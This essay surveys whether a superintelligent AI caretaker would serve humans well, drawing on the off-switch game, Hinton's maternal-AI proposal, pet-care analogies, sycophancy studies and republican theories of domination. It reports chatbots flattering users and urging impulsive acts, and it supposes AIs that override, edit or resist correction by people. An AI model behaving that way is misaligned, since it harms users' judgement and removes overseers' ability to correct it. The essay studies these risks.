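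Russell and colleagues worked out when this reason holds in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose a machine is considering whether to move an old man to a flat near the hospital. It thinks the move would be good for him with probability *p*, where *p* is more than a half. A good move scores 10, a bad one scores −10 and staying put scores 0. If the man gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right, the expected scores are:

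moving him without asking = 10 × (2*p* − 1)

asking him first = 10 × (*p* − *e*)

Asking is better when *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*, that is, when the man is less likely to be wrong than the machine. Suppose he is wrong 10% of the time. A machine that is 60% sure scores 2 by acting and 5 by asking, so it asks. At 95% sure, it scores 9 by acting and 8.5 by asking, so it moves him without asking.

This is a problem if machines come to understand people far better than people understand themselves, because a machine's reason to defer would weaken just as the machine became more powerful. One answer is that the man may care about making the decision himself. If being asked is worth even one point to him, asking is again the better choice, by 9.5 to 9. But the machine would have to learn that he values this, and it might conclude that he values his safety more.

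Russell also worries that even machines that do their job well could cause enfeeblement, his term for the loss of skill and independence in people for whom machines do everything. As Rousse (2026) explains in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Russell fears that people will lose the knowledge to maintain their civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". He doesn't think better engineering alone can prevent this. He also wants a culture that values autonomy and ability, so that people keep learning to do things a machine could do for them.

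### Who decides, and who grows up

| Model | Whose judgement of our good prevails? | Can we overrule it? | Are we expected to grow more capable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton's AI mother | The AI's | No, though our needs would sway it | Unclear; babies grow up, but he calls us the babies |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | The AI's, within goals its builders set | Only if the AI predicts that a strong majority would object | He hopes so, but control passes to a smarter AI |
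| Yudkowsky's CEV | Ours, as the AI predicts it would be with more knowledge and thought | Perhaps through a Last Judge before launch, and later by voting | Yes |
| Tegmark's protector god | The AI's, in secret | No | Not necessarily; it preserves our feeling of control |
| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | The AI's | No | No |
| Tegmark's zookeeper | The AI's | No | No |
| Russell's preference-learning machine | Ours, as the AI infers it from our behaviour | Yes, while the AI thinks we may know better | He wants us to, but thinks it depends on our culture |

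Yudkowsky and Russell both give the last word to human wishes, but a machine has to interpret those wishes. The difference between them and the benevolent dictator therefore depends on how well the machine interprets people, and on whether they can correct it. (Even if its care is excellent, people might still object to living under a power they cannot refuse.)

### Care that keeps and care that raises

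A dog's owner and a child's parent both provide food, shelter and medicine, but the parent also tries to make the care unnecessary. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, thinks researchers have neglected the intelligence this takes. As Rousse summarises her view, a good caregiver supports the other person's developing agency and does not steer them towards a fixed result. Even a devoted parent can fail by this standard if they have already decided that their daughter will be a doctor.

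Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, applies the distinction to machines. He argues that true care includes empowering people to care for each other "and also to no longer need care". He illustrates the opposite with E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live alone in small rooms and a vast Machine meets their needs. Babies who promise to be too strong are killed at birth, on the grounds that an athlete would never be happy there. The Machine's care suits the people who live under it partly because those it wouldn't suit are killed. Breeders have done something milder to dogs by producing animals that fit life with people.

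In Ray Bradbury's story *The Veldt* (1950), a house cooks, cleans and ties the children's shoes. The father removes a machine that paints pictures so that his son will learn to paint. The boy says he only wants to look, listen and smell. Christian uses the scene to question the hope that people will turn to the arts once machines do their chores.

Care that keeps its recipients dependent is not always a failure. It becomes a loss when they could have grown, which is true of most people but hardly true of dogs. Most dogs do not suffer from never learning to get their own food. Christian points out that a hospice cannot prepare its patients for independence, though it can still prepare them for an experience of their own.

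Raising someone also involves refusing them things, so it doesn't rule out paternalism. The machines Christian describes would be poorly suited to refusing. In inverse reinforcement learning, a method Russell set out in 1998, a machine watches what a person does, infers what they are trying to achieve and helps them do it. Children of 18 months do something similar when they open a door for an adult whose hands are full. But a machine that watches a compulsive gambler would infer that the gambler wants to gamble and would help them do so.

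Christian lists four possible grounds for refusing what a person wants. The carer may have goals of its own, may be acting for the person's future self, may be putting the person's higher goals above lower ones, or may have some more objective idea of what is good for them. Keeping a dog lean serves its future self, while neutering it often serves the owner's goals. A machine that could cite only its own goals would deserve more suspicion than one that could show a gambler his own written request to be kept out of casinos.

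Rousse thinks Russell's idea of enfeeblement leaves out the most important loss. People could forget how to run a power station and still lead full lives, but he fears they will also lose the ability to care about anything. He treats caring as a set of skills that need practice:

- noticing that something matters before working out what use it is
- putting a vague concern into words
- committing to a person or project without knowing how it will turn out
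- making requests and promises to other people and keeping them.

An AI that drafts a difficult letter to a friend after a quarrel saves its user an hour, but the user may have needed to write the letter to understand the quarrel. Rousse calls this kind of help "catering" and wants designers to build systems that help people do such work themselves.

Rousse's argument is philosophical, and he offers no measurements of people losing these skills. Chess is an encouraging counterexample, because computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s and millions of people still care about getting better. But chess players chose a hobby that already had no practical use. Writing to a friend or settling a dispute at work is a chore as well as a skill, so people have more reason to hand it over, and his worry seems strongest for skills like these.

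### Does a baby control its mother?

Hinton's analogy works best for how a baby gets its mother's attention. A crying baby can get an exhausted adult out of bed several times a night, although it can't force anyone to come. If a superintelligence responded to human distress that reliably, people would be much safer than Hinton thinks they are now.

But the baby has almost no control over what its mother decides. She chooses what it eats, where it lives and whether it is vaccinated, and she overrules it whenever she thinks she should. A begging dog also influences its owner, and sometimes gets food that is bad for it. In both cases the weaker party has influence only because the stronger one cares, and it cannot correct a mistake that the caretaker doesn't notice. So even if the analogy holds, people would have only influence over a superintelligence, which is much less than control.

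The bond between mother and child also evolved because children carry their mothers' genes. Humans and AIs share no genes, so builders would have to train an AI to form the attachment and then find out whether it was real. Boran reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's argument that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. She adds that a machine that only simulates caring might stop when its incentives change. She also calls the metaphor sexist, because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. She would put the effort into governance and accountability instead. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, also publicly disagreed with the framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

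Hinton doesn't seem to have answered these critics directly, but some of his remarks bear on their objections. He admitted at the Las Vegas conference that he did not know how to build the instinct into a machine. He does argue that it would last, since most caring AI mothers would not want to get rid of it "because they don't want us to die". This is a reasonable reply to the worry about changing incentives if the care is real to begin with. The word "most" is less reassuring, because a single superintelligence without the instinct might cause a disaster.

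By the same argument, mistakes would be harder to fix. An AI that protects its maternal instinct from change would also protect a slightly wrong version of it, such as one that made the AI care about keeping people safe but very little about their freedom. Yudkowsky saw this problem in 2004 and so wanted a design that could be rewritten. Thagard's objection may matter less than it first appears, because if a machine reliably acted for people's good, it would make little difference to them whether hormones were involved. Li could accept all of that and still object that babies have very little agency.

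A baby also grows up, and in twenty years it may be as capable as its mother and able to move out. Hinton's AI would start far ahead of people and might well keep improving, so they could not expect to catch up unless they changed themselves a great deal, as Goertzel hopes some will. A creature that its caretaker loves, looks after and never expects to grow up is more like a pet than a child. Hinton could reply that children can flourish without ever equalling their parents, and that a good AI mother would want people to become as capable as they can. But he would need to make that aim part of the proposal, because a strong instinct to protect does not guarantee it.

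### What developers say about paternalism

Today's AI developers mostly describe something closer to the assistant that Hinton thinks won't be enough. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other institutions, argues that AI should actively help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. It accepts that this could become paternalistic if a system has hidden ideas about the good life and nudges everyone towards them.

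Laukkonen and colleagues' solution is to let users decide what the system should aim for. Some people might choose an AI that simply follows instructions, while others might choose one that supports their long-term development. They call this "consented guidance", in contrast to "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets the goals. A user who asks an AI in the morning to discourage online shopping after midnight has consented to guidance, but the same user may tell it at 1 a.m. to stop. If the AI complies at once, the arrangement is worth little. If it refuses, it overrules what the person wants now because of what they wanted earlier. Unlike a dog put on a diet, though, the user can set the terms in advance.

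Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, and plays a crucial role in training it. In the January 2026 text, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, but warn that people find paternalism and moralising disrespectful. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy. Claude should also avoid encouraging reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get help with learning. This is close to Christian's idea of care that raises, except that the user decides whether to be raised.

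Anthropic also sets firmer limits on what Claude may do. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the constitution forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity. On a natural reading, Claude could not help install even a kind dictator. The rule would do less to prevent enfeeblement, since people could hand over one task after another without anyone trying to disempower them.

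OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, gives more weight to user choice. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI described the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers, and aimed to maximise their autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. A tool that does what its users ask is unlikely to be paternalistic, but it could easily cater to them in Rousse's sense, by writing every difficult letter they would rather not write.

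These documents describe what the companies intend, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Training on users' approval can also make a model more inclined to please them. The policies are written for users who can close the window, ignore the advice or switch to another company's model, none of which would be possible with Hinton's AI mother.

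## Would a far more intelligent caretaker avoid the mistakes owners make?

A caretaker that nobody can dismiss, like the AI mother Hinton proposes, would need to be very good at the job. We might expect a superintelligence to be, since so many pets suffer because their owners don't know enough. A family that buys ten fish and a new tank together has usually never heard of the bacteria the fish depend on. An owner who thinks a stiff old dog is just slowing down has missed that it is in pain. These mistakes come from a lack of knowledge, and a machine that could continuously monitor a dog's gait and sleep would make very few of them.

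Errors of motive happen when the caretaker's tastes or convenience shape the dependent's life. Many Danish owners of French bulldogs knew the breed was unhealthy and still expected to choose it again. A more intelligent owner with the same taste would be better at finding a flat-faced puppy and a good surgeon, but would have no new reason to prefer a dog with a longer muzzle.

Many mistakes involve both ignorance and motive. An owner who overfeeds a begging dog may not realise that it is fat, or may know but find refusing too unpleasant. In the arthritis trials, owners saw improvements that hadn't happened, probably because they hoped for them, and vets, who knew far more, made the same mistake about as often. So a motive can distort what a caretaker believes, and expertise only partly prevents this.

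Even an aligned superintelligence, one with the goals its makers intended, could make errors of motive, because those goals could include the makers' own tastes. Breeders similarly produced flat-faced dogs because buyers liked them. Training might also produce a goal that is only close to the intended one.

### How more power can make a biased caretaker worse

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A machine looks after a town and can make its people calmer. It chooses a setting, *x*, from 0 (no change) up to the limit of its technology. A little more calm does people good, but too much makes them listless. The machine also likes calm people, and counts calm as good in itself:

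true welfare = 10*x* − *x*²

bias = 10*x*

assessed welfare = true welfare + bias = 20*x* − *x*²

It always picks the setting with the highest assessed welfare.

| Highest setting available | Setting it picks | True welfare | Assessed welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 96 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

As the machine's technology rises to 5, its care improves, and an observer would have no reason to suspect a bias. Beyond 5, true welfare falls while the machine's assessment of it keeps rising. At 10, people are no better off than if the machine had left them alone, but it gives this outcome its highest score.

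Better knowledge would not help the biased machine, because it may already know exactly how calm affects people. An unbiased machine that wrongly believes the best setting is 7 would give people a welfare of 21 instead of 25, but better evidence would correct its mistake.

The size of the bias matters a great deal. If the bias were 2*x* instead of 10*x*, the machine would never go past 6, and people would still get 24 of the possible 25.

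A wider choice also does no harm if the caretaker's tastes are unrelated to welfare. Suppose that welfare and bias vary independently across the options, each following the same bell curve, and the caretaker picks the option with the highest sum of the two. The true welfare of its pick will be about 1.1 standard deviations above average with 10 options, and about 2.3 with 1,000. An unbiased caretaker would reach 1.5 and 3.2. The biased caretaker's dependents gain less from the extra options, but they still gain. More options lower true welfare only if the trait the caretaker likes harms the dependent when taken far enough, as a flat face harms a dog.

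### Have people got better at looking after cats?

The hopeful case for a machine caretaker can start with cats. A cat cannot describe what it wants or force anyone to provide it, but people have worked out much of what cats want and provided more of it as they became more capable. The ancient Egyptians treated cats fairly well, and modern owners can add laser toys and MRI scans. Morals have also improved since medieval times, when some Europeans burned live cats for fun.

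People also don't fill rooms with cats on heroin, although a crude measure of feline pleasure might favour it. On this view, people learned what cats want well enough to keep acting on that knowledge as technology changed, and most past mistreatment came from lack of skill. If so, a superintelligence that cared about people might treat them better as it became more capable.

Sceptics reply that a wildcat wouldn't be happy with a territory the size of a flat, or with being neutered. A defender can answer that pet cats generally live longer than wild ones and don't have to fear attack at night. That is a fair point about safety, but it doesn't address the boredom and weight gain that often come with life indoors.

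Pugs are a harder case for the optimist. We would be horrified to find that aliens had bred some humans to be as different from us as pugs are from wolves, even if the aliens were fond of them. People have done this to some cats too, such as flat-faced Persians and Scottish Folds. But they may have changed cats less than dogs because cats already caught mice, which was the main job people had for them. People had many jobs for dogs and reshaped them for each one. A superintelligence with many uses for people might treat them more like dogs than cats.

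Chickens are another problem for the argument. People became more capable of caring for chickens over the same period, but used much of that ability to pack more of them into sheds. Greater capability helped cats mainly because people liked them and wanted them to be comfortable. The record with cats is evidence against a large bias in their case, because people have long been able to breed them into extreme shapes, yet most cats still look much like their wild ancestors. But as the illustration shows, a caretaker's record can improve for a long time before its bias starts to do harm.

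### Would an AI that liked people want to change them?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the risks of superintelligence, disagree. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI caretaker to people who love nature. Given the power, even a committed conservationist might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least give an anaesthetic to animals that parasites are eating alive. The conservationist sincerely wants to preserve nature, but their other wishes affect what they would preserve. An AI would have other preferences too, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might keep a version of humanity "edited to be more palatable to it".

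They also think it would not be enough for an AI to share most human values. In one thought experiment, a superintelligence has every human value except a liking for novelty, and it makes people repeat the same best day forever. In another, its goal is "free people getting what they want", which can be interpreted in many ways. It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let their values change while quietly steering them towards its own tastes.

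Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions, since they expect an AI built with current methods would not care about people even in these ways. They also think good behaviour by today's AIs is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, because it would have options that no current system has. A dog breeder in 1850 could not have produced a modern pug in one generation, so nobody could have learned from his dogs what he would do with gene editing.

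The disagreement with the optimists is partly about what happens when an AI's values are slightly wrong. In the illustration, a small bias lowered people's welfare by only one point out of 25, because welfare declined gradually on either side of the best setting. The missing taste for novelty is a different kind of error, because leaving out one value can ruin an outcome that is excellent in every other way. Nobody has shown which kind of error training would produce. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers wouldn't have to list every human value by hand, because an AI could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to achieve, but they doubt that current methods could reliably instil that goal.

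### What would the ants have wanted?

Even a caretaker with all the facts and no tastes of its own might not know what serving its dependents means. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it. He presents the story as seven fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants under different rules.

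| What the humans may do | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Help with tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies, and the humans have never studied disease |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies in order to spear them |
| Study freely, but act only as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
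| Only tell the ants things | They cannot explain infection, and the fungus spreads |
| Take only actions that ants could recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not make an antifungal drug |
| Anything that leaves ant hills unchanged | They colonise the galaxy to protect the ants, which can never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council of humans argues over theories and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

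The anteater farms are a mistake of motive, since the humans care more about the kill than about the ants. Several of the other rules seem designed to prevent this, and they do it by forbidding actions the ants could not understand, including those that would have saved them. A strict rule that a superintelligence may do only what people understand could likewise forbid actions that would save people.

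The council in the last story resembles Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would also act on what people would want if they knew more. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer. An ant that understood relativity would be so unlike real ants that its wishes might be a poor guide to theirs. The council might settle for maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be acting on a human theory of what is good for ants.

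A caretaker can learn some of what an animal likes without such theories. Researchers let zebrafish choose and found that they liked pictures of gravel. But a preference test works only for options the animal can experience, and an ant cannot try out a spaceship and then judge whether its colony should have gone.

Conitzer also considers reasons why people might not be in the ants' position. Humans might be able to understand everything important, given enough time and help, though he sees no reason to be confident of that. And many researchers may have in mind an AI that is much faster than people, or better at engineering, but that people could still understand and usefully guide. If people could not usefully guide a superintelligence, he thinks a lot would depend on whether there are moral facts for it to discover, because we might be more comfortable leaving decisions to it if there are.

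### What people can do that pets can't

A dog in pain can only change its behaviour and rely on its owner to notice, whereas a human patient can tell a doctor where the pain is, refuse the treatment, and explain what matters more to them than their health. People can also discuss a plan before anyone carries it out, which gives a caretaker evidence that no preference test could.

AI systems also start with a great deal of information about people. Developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, including complaints, diaries and arguments about how to live, and then adjust them using human judgements of their answers. Dog owners have no written accounts from dogs and no ratings by dogs of the care they receive. A machine caretaker should therefore make fewer errors of knowledge about people than people make about dogs, even without any advantage in intelligence.

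In other ways, an AI caretaker could do worse than pet owners. Many millions of people own pets, and they make different mistakes at different times. Vets can compare one owner's dog with another's, and buyers can switch to a healthier breed. A single AI could make the same mistake with everyone at once, leaving nobody outside its care for comparison. It could also spread the mistake much faster. French bulldogs took years to spread through British homes, whereas a software company can change how its chatbot treats hundreds of millions of people in a day or two.

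A powerful AI could also change what people want, which would make their complaints less useful as evidence. People bred dogs to enjoy human company, so a dog's contentment in a home partly reflects what its breeders wanted. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a forum post about AI and selective breeding, asks whether people bred for docility could even question their situation. The post gives no evidence that an AI would breed people this way, and doing so would take generations. But an AI that talks to people every day might influence them much sooner, and researchers have begun to measure this influence in chatbots.

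### Do people approve of chatbots that serve them badly?

Training a chatbot on users' approval does not reliably make it a good caretaker, because users do not always prefer the answers that do them good. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). This behaviour is called sycophancy.

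During training, a developer scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI had added a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting the flattery. Before the launch, the usual evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the update because users' reactions were positive.

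The update finished rolling out on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on the 27th and began a full withdrawal on the 28th. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the mistake could reach many of them within days. The quick withdrawal is encouraging, but OpenAI was still able to restore the old version, and the flattery was crude enough for people to notice, whereas they might have missed a subtler bias.

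Experiments suggest that users like flattery even when it affects their judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. On forum posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The researchers chose only posts with that verdict, which makes the human figure zero, so the forum result exaggerates the gap between the models and ordinary human advisers.

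The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again. In the 2025 preprint of the study, they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality.

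Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to protect people much. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users are aware that models flatter them. In another experiment from the study, which used imagined conflicts, the effects were about the same whether people thought the advice came from an AI or a human. The study measured what people intended to do right after one conversation, so we don't know from it whether they eventually apologised.

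*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. It assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot.

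That difference is small, and people with the flattering chatbot spent no less time with others. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seems to explain part of why they were less satisfied with their friends. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

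*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind, tested whether a chatbot has more influence when it knows more about the user. The researchers asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user from a questionnaire, and some had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personal information. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they disclosed. The trial suggests that a chatbot can gain trust through daily use alone, but it did not test whether the advice helped anyone.

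Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a chatbot companion service, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. But only 439 of the 1,182 people answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts. Lonely people may be more likely to keep using a companion, so the study can't establish that the chatbots caused the lower well-being.

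### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for chatbot use that might weaken people's control over their own lives. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, using other Claude models to rate whether each might lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that did not fit their values. They call this disempowerment potential. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to a girlfriend may be giving up a good deal, unlike someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

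Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

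To see whether users minded, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When there were signs that harm had actually happened, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was far lower than average among users who had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it.

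Something similar happens with flat-faced dogs, whose owners are less likely to want the breed again only if they recognise its breathing problems. Ratings can correct a harm that users notice, but they do little about a false belief, because users who still hold it think Claude was right.

The study has important limits. Users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The automatic ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed most regrets that came later. Among the rated conversations, worrying ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide, and the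 study can't separate these explanations from a change in the models.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely resembles the biased machine illustration. Developers often train a separate preference model to predict which answers people will prefer. The researchers had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They then used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the highest-rated answer from larger and larger sets.

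When the preference model had more answers to choose from, the share of disempowering answers it picked hardly changed. If it had been strongly biased towards them, that share should have risen. This is better news than the thumbs-up ratings alone would suggest, and resembles the case in which a caretaker's tastes are unrelated to the harm. But if the model had favoured people's independence, the share should have fallen. Also, 32 answers is a tiny number compared with what a superintelligence could consider.

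These results come from systems far weaker than a superintelligence. A more intelligent system might better understand when flattery hurts people, and so avoid harming them out of ignorance. But if its training had rewarded approval, it would also be better at winning it, including from people it was harming.

### Would the Shepherd Test recognise good care?

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes the Shepherd Test to examine how an AI treats weaker beings. The test is named after shepherds, who protect their flocks and sometimes kill members of them. It would put a capable AI in charge of simpler ones. In one example, a household robot shares a home with a basic cleaning robot, a toy that often breaks and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot is rewarded only for how well the household runs, and observers see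 whether it helps, controls or sacrifices the others.

The test scores the AI from 0 to 1 on four measures: how far it uses weaker agents for its own goals, how far it controls them, how much care it gives without direct benefit to itself, and how highly it ranks its own survival. To pass, it must reach a threshold on all four. The thresholds for use, control and self-preservation are well above 0.5, while the one for care is in a middle range. Bouneffouf and colleagues don't give exact values, so the table below uses 0.7 for those three and 0.4 for care, with invented scores for two caretakers.

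| | Use | Control | Care | Self-preservation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A commercial puppy farmer who looks after his breeding bitches moderately well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Pass |
| A guardian who helps its dependents until they can manage without it | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.3 | Fail |

The guardian fails the test because it doesn't exploit anyone. But Bouneffouf and colleagues also write that an AI that passed would recognise the dangers of domesticating humans and avoid them. It is hard to see how an AI could do that and still score highly on using and controlling weaker beings. The researchers also want the AI to be able to justify its conduct morally, but none of the four scores measures that ability.

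The test makes more sense as a warning. Bouneffouf and colleagues describe the threshold as potentially dangerous, and an AI that used and controlled weaker agents while protecting itself would deserve attention. If passing is a warning sign, people should hope that their caretaker fails. But the researchers also suggest that regulators might one day certify AIs as "Shepherd-compliant", which would be a mistake if the certificate went to AIs that passed the test.

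Even with better thresholds, the test would measure only what the caretaker does, so the care score would not show whether the care worked. An owner who buys a useless supplement and gives it to an arthritic dog every day would score well. Researchers had to measure the dogs to learn that such treatments fail, and a test of good care would likewise have to examine the weaker agents, including whether they did better than others the AI had left alone.

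## Is good care enough if the one cared for cannot refuse it?

Suppose a superintelligence looked after people, always knew what was good for them, had no tastes of its own to satisfy, and kept everyone healthy, safe and happy. Some people would welcome this. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) notes that Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, has said we want to be "the family pet". The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks it would be a disaster however well the AI behaved, because people could not stop it if it behaved differently.

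### Why a kind master is still a master

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of republicanism. In political philosophy, republicanism is a tradition on which people are free only if nobody has the power to impose their will on them. Many people have a simpler idea, called negative liberty, on which you are free as long as nobody actually stops you doing what you want. A slave whose master never gives an order has plenty of negative liberty but is not free in the republican sense.

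On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can interfere or not as it pleases, and nothing forces it to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes but can pick up the reins at any moment.

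A tax office interferes with people far more than this rider interferes with the horse, but it need not dominate them, because citizens can challenge its decisions and vote out the government that oversees it. A dog's owner dominates the dog, even if he lets it go anywhere in the house, because the dog has no such control over him.

Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which can be simplified to these:

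1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. Nobody is free while something dominates them, so we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues mainly that a friendly AI would dominate us. One objection is that the AI would interfere only for our good. He replies that a dictator who does the same is still a dictator, because his subjects would lose their freedom as soon as he changed his mind.

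Another objection is that the AI could ask people what they want and then do it, as Stuart Russell proposes. Sparrow thinks this objection has some merit, but that being consulted is not enough. In his view, a government's power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". The government must justify its actions in terms citizens accept, and unconvinced citizens must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, even if it listened to them.

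Sparrow argues that even if designers could guarantee that an AI would never want to harm anyone, it would still dominate people if it could harm them whenever it wanted to. He thinks people would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Making the AI's motives permanent would also preserve any error in its idea of what people's interests are.

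Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Citizens of a good republic can do this even if some are rich and others poor. Sparrow expects people could not do it with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats please the people who feed them, and worrying about how it might react would make it hard for them to plan.

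The eyeball test is the weakest part of his case. It shows whether people feel dominated, but their feelings are good evidence of whether they are dominated only if they understand their situation. A well-treated dog will happily look its owner in the eye even though the owner has almost complete power over it.

### Would the same argument make God unwelcome?

Luck replies that Sparrow's argument applies equally well to God. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal idea of God as a being who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a being could interfere in any human choice, and people could neither overthrow it nor face it as an equal. If Sparrow is right, we should hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks that anyone who would like there to be a God, believer or not, has to reject one of Sparrow's steps.

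Sparrow could accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God. Sparrow could also point out that this God is perfectly good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make an AI good and then find out whether they had succeeded. That difference matters a great deal in practice, but it doesn't help him here, because he claims that even guaranteed benevolence would not be enough.

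Luck then questions whether we should want to be completely free. He imagines two futures in which people have a friendly superintelligence, become decadent and decide to attack alien civilisations before they can become a threat. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests and prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates people. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have while something can still stop us for the right reasons.

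The example shows that freedom isn't all that matters, but it is about preventing harm to others. Most people think the police should stop an attack, but it doesn't follow that anyone should have unchecked power over what people eat or whom they marry. A republican could add that the people in the story were about to dominate the aliens, so a power answerable to both sides would leave less domination overall.

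Luck's other example, parenting, is closer to care. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy. But Luck accepts that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, and he does not argue that people are too immature to govern themselves.

The dispute is therefore about the first premise, specifically how much we should want to be free. If freedom is one good among several, a superintelligence could dominate people and still be worth having, perhaps because it ended most disease. Sparrow's conclusion follows only if the loss of freedom outweighs everything the AI would provide. He doesn't quite claim this, since he allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind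 of dominator.

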